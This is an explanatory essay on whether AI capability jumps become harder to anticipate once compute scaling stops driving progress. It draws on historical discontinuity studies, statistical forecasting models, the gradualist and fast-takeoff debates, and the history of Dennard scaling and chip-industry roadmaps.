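# Does the end of a smooth scaling regime make capability jumps harder to anticipate?

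## What counts as smooth progress, and what counts as a jump?

For most of the past decade, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) improved their models mainly by training them with more computation, and performance rose along curves regular enough to guide large investments. A scaling regime is a period like this, in which one measurable input drives progress along a stable curve. Chipmakers had one for about thirty years, when smaller transistors made processors faster, but those gains stopped around 2005 and the industry's forecasts failed. AI developers now get a growing share of their improvements from methods other than larger first-stage training runs, which raises the question of whether progress will become jumpier and harder to forecast.

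This is a safety question because tests and safeguards need to be ready before a dangerous capability arrives. A test for whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon is of little use if such a model is already in circulation, and the safeguards needed after a worrying result also take time to build. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A steady trend eases the dilemma because planners can estimate when a capability will arrive and work back from that date.

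Compute is the computation that goes into an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, usually the percentage a model gets right.

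Scaling laws connect compute to loss, typically through a power law. In the simplest version

$$L = aC^{-b}, \qquad \log L = \log a - b\log C,$$

where $L$ is loss, $C$ is compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to data. The second form is the equation of a straight line, which is why a power law looks straight on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. If $b$ were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut loss by about 11%, at the small end of the range and at the large end alike. Bengio and colleagues caution that these laws are empirical regularities which may break down beyond the range of past experience.

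Two older regularities come from chipmaking. Dennard scaling is the rule that when transistors and their voltage shrink together, the transistors run faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That trend continued after Dennard scaling ended.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

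Someone who says that progress has become "discontinuous" may mean that its rate has changed, that a break in the trend surprised forecasters, that progress is more irregular around the new trend, or that the pace of progress now varies more between tasks. Any of these can be true without the others.

A hypothetical score with no upper limit has risen by 10 points a year and stands at 40 in year 4. The table shows some ways it could continue.

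| Continuation | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Faster and steady | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Faster and irregular | 40 | 42 | 75 | 78 | 120 |
| Faster and uneven: coding | 40 | 75 | 110 | 145 | 180 |
| Faster and uneven: legal work | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

In the "faster and steady" row, the only change is that the rate has doubled. Anyone who notices the new slope by year 6 can predict years 7 and 8 exactly, so a trend can speed up and still be easy to forecast. Something like this may have happened in AI. The research group Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index of general capability has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at more than twice the pace of older kinds of model.

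The row of scores doesn't show whether anyone foresaw the break. Suppose that in year 4 one forecaster extends the old line and predicts 50, 60, 70 and 80 for the next four years, while a colleague who knows a new method is coming predicts 60, 80, 100 and 120. Both are forecasting the same scores, but the first forecaster is 40 points out by year 8 and the colleague is right every time. To show that a break was unforeseen, one has to find the forecasts people made beforehand.

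The irregular row ends at the same 120 and has the same average rate of 20 points a year, but its yearly steps are 2, 33, 3 and 42. A forecaster who knew the new average and added 20 to the latest score each year would still miss by 17.5 points on average. This is the worst case for anyone scheduling a safety test. The row also illustrates lumpiness, the share of total progress that arrives in a few large steps.

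In the last two rows, the average of coding and legal work is 60, 80, 100 and 120, the same as in the steady row. A planner who watched only the average would see a regular trend while coding ran far ahead of it. One way to look for such divergence is to check whether models that rank high on one benchmark also rank high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. These correlations are fairly high, but some correlation is inevitable when newer models beat older ones at nearly everything.

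The difference between rate and irregularity has an exact form in Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who studied the costs of 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock whose typical size is $K$. Transistors and DRAM memory chips show that the two quantities can come apart. Their costs fell at similar logarithmic rates, 0.50 and 0.45 a year, but the noise was 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for memory. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead that uses an estimated drift $\hat\mu$, the error is

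$$\tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \text{the sum of the shocks in between}.$$

The left-hand term is the error from using the wrong rate, and it grows with every year of the forecast. The rest is irregularity, which would remain even if the rate were known exactly.

Forecasts can get worse after a trend break even if progress is exactly as regular as before, because the old data are a poor guide to the new rate and the forecaster has to start again with a short record. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, the expected squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, in units of the estimated yearly noise, is $\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$, where $m$ is the number of past yearly changes available. For a five-year forecast, a record of 20 changes gives a typical error of 2.6 times the yearly noise, and a record of five gives 4.5 times. Forecasts improve again as data accumulate.

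Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier, with the noise $K$ close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. By this formula, noise grows no faster than the rate, so fast technologies are not more erratic when noise is measured in years of their own progress. But this compares different technologies, and a single technology may behave differently when it speeds up. Their data include trend breaks, which they judged not large or common enough to prevent forecasting.

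### Jumps in years of progress

A jump is a single advance well above the previous trend. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with how AI may develop, measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, so that it can compare jumps in ships, explosives and software. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

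The answer depends on which rate counts as the earlier one. In the irregular row above, the final step of 42 points is a 3.2-year jump against the old rate of 10 a year, but only a 1.1-year jump against the new average of 20. Even the steady row would show a one-year jump every year if measured against the old rate. AI Impacts used judgement to choose the earlier rate. Its researchers usually assumed a linear or exponential trend, and when growth seemed to have entered a faster mode, they began a new trend at the third point.

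AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) calls a jump a "discontinuity", which is substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate and large if it equals at least a hundred. Across 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, the researchers counted 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large, from 63 separate events. Many of these departed from trends so sparse or noisy that surprises were to be expected, so the researchers used the label "robust" only for clear departures from a well-established trend. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons.

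On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, and 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one. These figures are higher than they would be for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. According to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, people first suggested technologies that seemed discontinuous, cursory research then eliminated the weaker suggestions, and the 32% is a share of the strong candidates that remained. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

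How many jumps there are also depends heavily on what one measures.

| Advance | Jump on one metric | Jump on another |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons (1945) | About 7,000 years, in energy per weight of explosive | No clear progress in cost-effectiveness |
| Eiffel Tower (1889) | About 10,000 years, in the tallest structure ever built | 54 years, in the tallest structure then standing |
| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | 2,085 years, in the speed of a short message | Possibly none for long messages |

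The cable's slowness explains the odd-looking telegraph entry. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following the steeper, hyperbolic curve that fits the naval record better.

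Features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, jump more often than other metrics. Grace reports 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features and 0.7 for all other metrics. Features are good to have but aren't the main point of the activity, and a single patron or an unusual purpose can lead to a large increase in one of them. The Paris Gun of the First World War was a poor weapon, but it fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile.

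Some jumps can be anticipated. When the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957, the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic jumped by about 500 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. But rockets had been gaining speed faster than aircraft for some time, and a missile has to travel very fast to coast across an ocean. Grace thinks someone following both trends could have predicted the jump.

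Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed their rate of progress sharply at some point, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. This suggests that jumps and new rates tend to occur together, which bears on what to expect when a scaling regime ends. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method explains part of the overlap, because the first points on a much steeper trend count as jumps until the researchers accept that the trend is new.

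Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, contained a jump of ten years. This is only weakly reassuring, because a model that arrived even one year ahead of trend would upset any current schedule for safety testing. A ten-year threshold is sensible for cathedrals, but jumps in AI are more usefully measured in months.

### One model, several scales

AI progress can look smooth on one metric and sudden on another. If a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row, and successive models get each step right 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of the time, they will solve 1%, 12%, 36% and 82% of such problems, assuming errors are independent. Gradual progress on each step then looks like a sudden new ability when only complete solutions count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the dispute over such "emergent abilities", in which critics showed that exact-match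 accuracy can appear to leap while the loss follows a smooth power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing pass/fail marks with a continuous score where possible, varying the prompts, and checking whether the jump remains.

This is good advice for forecasters, but the jump on the pass/fail metric is still real. A cyberattack that is 95% correct usually fails. If the danger comes from complete success, a safety test has to measure complete success, and the continuous score is useful as an early warning.

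An index that combines many benchmarks still depends on how capability is measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single numerical scale. The method assumes that a benchmark score rises roughly in line with capability until the test becomes too easy, then stays near 100%. After that, the test can't show how far ahead a new model is.

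Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in cyber capability, but estimates of how far it was ahead of trend differ widely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack on a known weakness, and found the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding unknown weaknesses was much less clear. Companies using the model reported a great many more of them, but they had also received large sums to spend on the search, and the model found one minor flaw in the heavily audited code of the curl project. *How good is Mythos?* used public comparisons and put the model level with the trend or a few weeks ahead on cyber tests, and about three months ahead on a software engineering benchmark.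 Epoch AI attributes part of this disagreement to scores from an earlier, weaker version of the model and to tests where scores were already near the maximum.

The choice of starting point matters as much here as it did for the *Great Eastern*. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own capability index, which the company used to estimate how much progress had accelerated by the time of Mythos Preview. The new rate was 1.86 times the old one with the break placed at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with the break placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. Both figures depend on a single high point at the end of the series, and the next model Anthropic announced, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

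## Why might progress become less regular when a scaling law gives out?

A scaling law lets developers buy progress. A company that knows how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss can choose the size of its next improvement, pay for it and estimate when it will arrive. Nobody can order an invention in this way. The argument that progress becomes less regular after a scaling regime starts from this difference:

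1. While a scaling law holds, progress is the sum of many increments of one input, and developers plan the size and date of each.
2. Eventually the input stops paying for itself.
3. Further progress then has to come from new methods.
4. Useful new methods are few and unequal in value, and nobody knows when the next one will come.
5. Progress therefore varies more from year to year, and its past rate becomes a weaker guide.

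A scaling law can hold long after anyone can afford the compute needed for further large gains. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, and halving it again takes another factor of a million. Most of the dispute is about whether useful inventions are few, and whether their irregular arrival would make the progress of a whole industry irregular.

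### A model with random steps

Suppose that improvements arrive at random and independently, at an average of $n$ a year, and that their sizes have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A year's progress averages $nm$. Its variance is $nm^2$ from the varying number of steps plus $ns^2$ from their varying sizes. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread of a year's progress:

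$$\frac{\sqrt{n(m^2+s^2)}}{nm}=\sqrt{\frac{1+s^2/m^2}{n}}.$$

| Steps a year | Spread, equal steps | Spread if $s = 2m$ | Chance of a quarter with no step | Typical error of a five-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 22% | Practically zero | 6% |
| 12 | 29% | 65% | 5% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 112% | 37% | 32% |

The last column assumes equal steps and a forecaster who estimates the rate from five years of data. At four steps a year, more than a third of quarters bring no progress, so a few months without progress would be poor evidence that it had stalled.

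How much steps vary in size can matter as much as how many there are. If the standard deviation of their sizes is three times the mean, progress from a hundred steps a year is as erratic as progress from ten equal ones. Progress is steadier over longer periods. With four equal steps a year, the spread is 50% over one year but 16% over ten. An investor with a ten-year horizon might hardly notice the irregularity, but it would certainly be noticeable to someone deciding whether a safety test must be ready by next quarter.

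The formula applies only to steps that arrive at random. A company that trains a model ten times larger every two years also progresses in big steps, but it knows when they are coming. Losing a scaling law makes progress harder to predict even if the steps don't get larger.

### Are useful inventions few?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing in 2008 about how suddenly AI would improve, on a blog they shared, and they later turned the exchange into a book. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from roughly human ability to vastly greater ability in a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected a gradual change with many contributors, like the Industrial Revolution.

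In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that intelligence is just the ability to do many mental tasks, which probably takes thousands of good software modules, so there is no single place to improve it. In nine years of working in AI, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He also thought that most good software ideas have to wait for cheap enough hardware. If so, hardware costs partly determine when inventions arrive, and inventions would slow down when hardware progress did.

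Hanson left AI research in the 1990s, but newer evidence supports the same view. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year over the past decade. They attribute this mostly to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They estimate that computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year and spending grew 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for about 45% of the combined growth, so ideas were already contributing nearly half of progress during the scaling regime, and doing so fairly steadily. It is uncertain whether the small improvements would have kept coming without a transformer to improve.

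A reader's comment under another Overcoming Bias post gives a rare breakdown of one program's gains. The program, which beat human champions at the board game Arimaa, had gained about 400 rating points in its last year. Most of the changes were small, as Hanson would expect, but a few added 25 to 35 points each, and the top two added 80 each, together about 40% of the gain.

Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that discarded human knowledge of the game and still surpassed its predecessors. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that one big advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big advances occur, any more than one big earthquake should. He proposed looking at citations, which have nearly the same distribution in most research fields after dividing by the field's average. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records the conclusion that, by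 this measure, academic progress isn't lumpy in any field.

This is weak evidence. The shared distribution is roughly lognormal, so a small number of papers collect a large share of the citations in every field. Hanson also noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its absolute size. If so, the distribution would look the same in a field of tiny improvements and a field of enormous ones.

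### Averaging over firms

An industry might progress steadily even if each company in it progresses erratically. Hanson pointed out that nations grow more steadily than firms because a nation adds up the work of many teams. In the random-steps model, if ten firms each make four equal steps a year on average, their mean progress has a spread of 16%, compared with 50% for one firm.

That result requires the firms to be independent. If each of $k$ firms has spread $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two firms' yearly progress is $\rho$, their average has a spread of

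$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten firms have a spread of 37%, and adding more firms cannot bring it below 35%. Published papers, copied products and staff who change employers all raise the correlation. Hanson mainly asked whether one project could outrun the rest of the world, and sharing is a good reason to doubt that it could. But when every firm adopts the same method within a few months, the whole industry's capabilities jump together.

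The date when the first company gains a capability also matters more to a safety planner than averages do, because the danger begins then. Suppose each of ten firms would need ten years on average to find a method, and a discovery is equally likely at any moment. The first discovery then comes after one year on average, but the standard deviation of the wait is also one year. More competitors make the expected date earlier and narrow the range of likely dates, but the planner still can't tell whether the discovery will come next month or in two years.

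Hanson also applied the averaging argument to a single system. He argued that software with near-human ability across the economy would be more like a nation than a product, so one innovation would make little difference to its total ability. Yudkowsky expected that one change could improve many abilities at once, in which case the argument fails.

### Gradual progress and shifting investment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the gradualist view in a 2018 essay and later debated Yudkowsky at length. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their debate. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a full four years before it first doubled within one year. He reasoned that anyone who can build a very useful machine could have built a slightly less useful one a little earlier, and would have had good reason to. He still put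 the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful weaker version, such as a nuclear bomb, which either explodes or doesn't. His other example was the jump from chimpanzees to humans, which took about the same increase in neurons as the earlier step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, but only the later step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could greatly improve that neglected ability. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and would not pass up an easy tenfold improvement.

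This reply depends on companies moving money and staff to more productive methods when one method yields less. Total progress should then change less than progress from any one method. Christiano accepted that progress can jump in neglected fields. In the debate, he guessed that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go, and explained this partly by the arrival of a large laboratory in a field of individual programmers.

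But a rich industry can still neglect a promising method. Suppose a company raises a method's share of its compute from 1% to 50%. The method's compute grows fiftyfold in one budget cycle, an increase that would take almost two and a half years at the fivefold annual growth of the largest training runs. Once the method has half the compute, its compute can grow little faster than the total. Shifting investment can therefore keep the long-run average rate of progress on course while causing a burst followed by a slowdown. Someone who knew the budget could anticipate both. Money can't help immediately, though, if nobody has yet thought of a method worth funding.

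### Successive S-curves

Progress within one technology often follows an S-curve. The website Farnam Street explains that early spending on a new product achieves little, progress becomes rapid once the key knowledge is in place, and further gains then become harder and more expensive. An industry can still improve steadily if a new technology starts to improve rapidly as the old one slows.

Suppose that each new method adds 1, 3, 3 and 1 points over four years and is then exhausted. If a new method arrives every two years, the industry gains exactly 4 points every year, because one method's slow years coincide with another's fast years. If one method arrives two years late and the later ones are delayed equally, the yearly gains become 4, 4, 3, 1, 1, 3, 4. The steady gains depended on when the methods arrived, and the first drop, from 4 to 3, would look like an ordinary disappointing year.

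Sometimes no new technology takes over when the current one levels off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Faster aircraft may have been possible, but nobody had enough reason to pay for them.

Forecasters who know that every curve eventually flattens tend to predict the flattening too early. The same essay describes how United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and how energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted flattening curves to this measure, but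 the next model exceeded their forecast.

If one knows nothing about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version used there, the chance that a trend of age $t$ changes within the next $u$ years is $u/(t+u)$, so a seven-year-old trend in AI has a 22% chance of changing within two years. The essay questions whether the underlying distribution makes sense for AI, and the estimate depends on when one thinks the trend began. Still, the rule illustrates how a new trend could be less dependable than the old one it replaces. A 30-year-old trend has about a 3% chance of changing in the next year, while a two-year-old trend has a 33% chance, even if both have been perfectly smooth so far.

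### Roadmaps

A published timetable can also make progress more regular. A chipmaker won't build a factory for a new kind of chip unless it expects the machines and materials it needs to be ready, and suppliers won't develop those unless they expect a buyer. If all of them plan for the same date, each has a reason to meet it. The forecast then comes true partly because they believed it, as people often say of the chip industry's roadmap.

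A shared roadmap works best for problems that engineers already know how to approach. Its deadlines can help companies coordinate work on many known tasks, but they can't supply a missing idea. When a roadmap fails, every company that relied on it is wrong at the same time, so coordination makes small surprises rarer but leaves the industry more exposed to a large one.

A sudden change in research effort would also make a roadmap less reliable. Yudkowsky argued that the pace of Moore's law depends on how much thought people put into making chips, so researchers who thought a million times faster would not need the usual year and a half for the next doubling. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, which would make the acceleration more gradual.

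### Evidence from technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested how well simple trends predict the costs of technologies. From each year their data allowed, they forecast later costs by extending the average of the previous five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. By their basic formula, the typical error should grow from about 1.5 times the yearly noise after one year to 14 times after twenty. The real errors grew at much the same pace but were about 40% larger, which Farmer and Lafond could explain by assuming that good and bad years come in runs.

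They found little sign that extreme forecast errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. We would expect more of them if rare, enormous inventions dominated progress. Forecasts also improved with longer records, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Beyond that, fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for a test. If trends had often broken sharply, older data would have made the forecasts worse.

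A trend that looks smooth over several decades can also be very uneven from year to year. In their figures for transistor costs, the yearly noise was 48% of the average yearly improvement, about what four equal random steps a year would produce. Some of that noise comes from prices and imperfect data, so the true number of steps could be much larger.

Costs are probably a favourable case for the gradualists. An invention lowers a product's average cost only as factories adopt it, whereas a new AI model has most of its abilities on the day of release. Grace's survey found far more jumps in product features than in other metrics. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

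Forecasting from a different variable doesn't help much either. Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units made, instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on time, and found that they usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### What would tell the two views apart?

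If a few large inventions now drive AI progress, scores should scatter more widely around the new trend than they did around the old one, with the scatter measured in months of progress. If there are still enough inventions for their differences to average out, the trend may be steeper or shallower, but the scatter should stay about the same. Long gaps between steps would also suggest that progress depends on a few large inventions, since a quarter without a step is about seven times as likely at four steps a year as at twelve. Release dates complicate this test, because a company that saves up ten small improvements for one launch makes steady research look like a jump.

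Hanson said that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one, and we can use the random-steps model to calculate how much stronger. Suppose one person thinks large lumps come once a decade and another thinks they come once a year. Under the second view, at least one lump within a year is about seven times as likely as under the first, and at least two are about 56 times as likely.

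Developers could settle more of the question by publishing how much each change contributed to a new model, as the Arimaa programmer did. The speed at which rivals catch up is also evidence. If they all make a similar jump within months, they are probably using the same method, and having many developers offers little protection against the next surprise. Christiano's test of world output is clear, but its result would come too late to help much with planning.

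Forecasts made in advance are a better test, and one can now be checked. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under exam conditions and without tools (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Someone who found both forecasters equally credible beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the bet was about how soon AI would reach a certain level, and a fast, smooth trend could have produced the same result. In a better bet on regularity, each side would predict how far next year's best score will deviate from the current trend.

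## How did Dennard scaling work, and was its end foreseen?

The chip industry published detailed forecasts of clock speed before and after Dennard scaling ended, so we can check what people foresaw. This section explains the physics first because the forecasters knew it and still got clock speeds wrong.

A processor's clock sets the pace at which its transistors switch. Engineers measure it in megahertz (MHz), or millions of ticks a second, and gigahertz (GHz), or billions. Each switch moves a little electric charge and turns some energy into heat. A transistor that switches at every tick uses power

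$$P = CV^2f,$$

where $C$ is capacitance (the charge that the transistor and its wires store per volt), $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the clock frequency. Most transistors switch on only some of the ticks, which lowers the total but doesn't change the reasoning below.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical factor for one generation of chips. Smaller transistors need shorter wires, so capacitance falls by 1.4. Voltage falls by 1.4 because the engineers lower it. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The new power per transistor is

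$$\frac{C}{1.4}\left(\frac{V}{1.4}\right)^2(1.4f)=\frac{CV^2f}{1.4^2}\approx\frac{P}{2}.$$

Each transistor also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each uses half the power, so the chip's total power stays the same. With a clock 1.4 times as fast, the chip does about 2.8 times as much switching per second with no extra heat.

Most of the saving comes from the voltage, which is squared in the formula. If engineers shrink the transistor but keep the voltage the same, the lower capacitance and the faster clock cancel out, and power per transistor stays at $P$. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat from each square millimetre doubles.

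| Change over one generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | Same | Same |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | Same |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | Same | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit of area | Same | × 2 | × 1.4 |
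| Power per unit of area after five generations | Same | × 32 | × 5.7 |

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor should conduct when the voltage on its control gate is above a certain threshold and block current when it is below. But heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to get across the barrier. The current that leaks through a switched-off transistor is roughly proportional to

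$$e^{-V_{th}/(\alpha kT/q)},$$

where $V_{th}$ is the threshold voltage, $kT/q$ is about 26 millivolts (mV) at room temperature, and $\alpha$ is a property of the transistor, typically about 1.3. The National Research Council gives the rule of thumb that leakage grows tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 mV.

The 26 mV depends only on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce it. Refrigerating the chip would, but for a computer in a home or office the cost usually outweighs the gain.

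Threshold voltages used to be around 800 mV, where leakage was too small to matter. Four generations of ideal shrinking would lower the threshold to about 210 mV and, by the rule of thumb, multiply leakage nearly a million times. Leakage that grows this fast is hard to see in the data until shortly before it becomes a problem. At 0.1% of a chip's power, it has no visible effect on the trend, but two generations of shrinking from a threshold of 400 mV would increase it a hundredfold.

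Leakage began to constrain designs at about the 130-nanometre generation of chips, and at the next, 90 nanometres, it noticeably affected total power. Engineers then almost stopped lowering the threshold voltage. This also kept them from lowering the supply voltage much, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two voltages. Designers could still trade a little more leakage for a little less switching power, but total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Beyond that point, lowering the threshold adds more leakage power than it saves in switching power.

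### Why clocks levelled off

The industry had never followed Dennard's rule exactly. For *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues collected specifications of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts until the early 1990s because other components used that voltage, and then fell only in proportion to the square root of transistor size. Between the 1985 Intel 80386 and the Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold and voltage fell about fourfold, but clock frequency rose 200-fold.

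Faster transistors explain only part of the rise in clock speeds. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors would have reached about 500 MHz if clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistor speeds. Designers got the rest mainly by pipelining, which splits each instruction into more and shorter stages, as on an assembly line, so that less has to happen in each clock cycle. At the end of the 1980s, a cycle was long enough for 60 to 90 logic gates to switch in sequence, compared with 12 to 25 by 2003–2004.

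Pipelining used a lot of power. Built with the same manufacturing technology, a Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as Intel's older i486 but use 23 times the power, according to the National Research Council. Power density should have risen 200-fold from the 80386 to the Pentium 4 under the formula $CV^2f$, because frequency rose 200-fold while a 16-fold rise in capacitance per unit of area cancelled out a 16-fold fall in the square of the voltage. Power-saving techniques such as switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip kept the actual increase to a little over 32-fold. Even so, processors were approaching 130 watts, the most that air cooling can handle.

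Clock speeds therefore rose because transistors got faster, pipeline stages got shorter and designers allowed chips to give off more heat. The last two trends were certain to end, but the overall curve didn't show this because it stayed smooth while they lasted. Something similar could happen in AI, where much of the growth in compute has come from rising budgets, which can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

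Clock speeds levelled off quickly once chips reached their heat limit. Kogge and Resnick (2013), in *Yearly Update*, tracked the ten fastest supercomputers of each year. Before 2004, the clock speeds of these machines sometimes grew by more than 50% a year for several years at a time, but after 2004 they were essentially flat. On desktops, the fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz, and its successors stayed between 3 and 4 GHz for years.

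Transistor counts kept rising even as clock speeds stalled. New manufacturing generations had arrived every two to three years up to 130 nanometres, and from 90 nanometres they arrived about every two years. Someone looking for signs of trouble in Moore's law would therefore have seen it speed up slightly.

The right-hand column of the first table shows how both could happen. With voltage and clock fixed, a shrink raises power density by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and designers can offset the increase by using the extra transistors for memory, which seldom switches, or for several simpler processor cores. But at constant power, each new generation now offered only about 1.4 times as much switching per second as the last, compared with 2.8 times under Dennard's rule.

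### What the industry forecast

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a 15-year forecast made jointly by chipmakers, their suppliers, universities and government laboratories. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States contributed. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues, 2002) published its main figures. Later figures come from the ITRS *Executive Summary* for 2005 and 2007.

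| Forecast | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock in 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| Clock in 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 9.2 GHz |
| Clock growth a year, 2007–2016 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Supply voltage in 2007 | 0.7 V | 1.1 V | 1.1 V |
| Supply voltage in 2016 | 0.4 V | 0.8 V | 0.8 V |
| Maximum power in 2016 | 288 W | 198 W | 198 W |

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) correctly foresaw one slowdown in clock frequency. It explained that frequency had been doubling with each generation, with a factor of 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from shorter pipeline stages. Its engineers expected the second factor to disappear, because overhead takes up much of each clock cycle when stages are very short. They therefore projected that frequency would rise 32% a year, from 1,684 MHz in 2001 to 5,173 MHz in 2005, and about 17% a year after that.

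The same chapter warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packaging more than 20-fold by 2016. ITRS treated this as a problem for designers to solve and left it out of the clock forecast. The three reasons it listed for slower clock growth all concerned pulses and pipelines.

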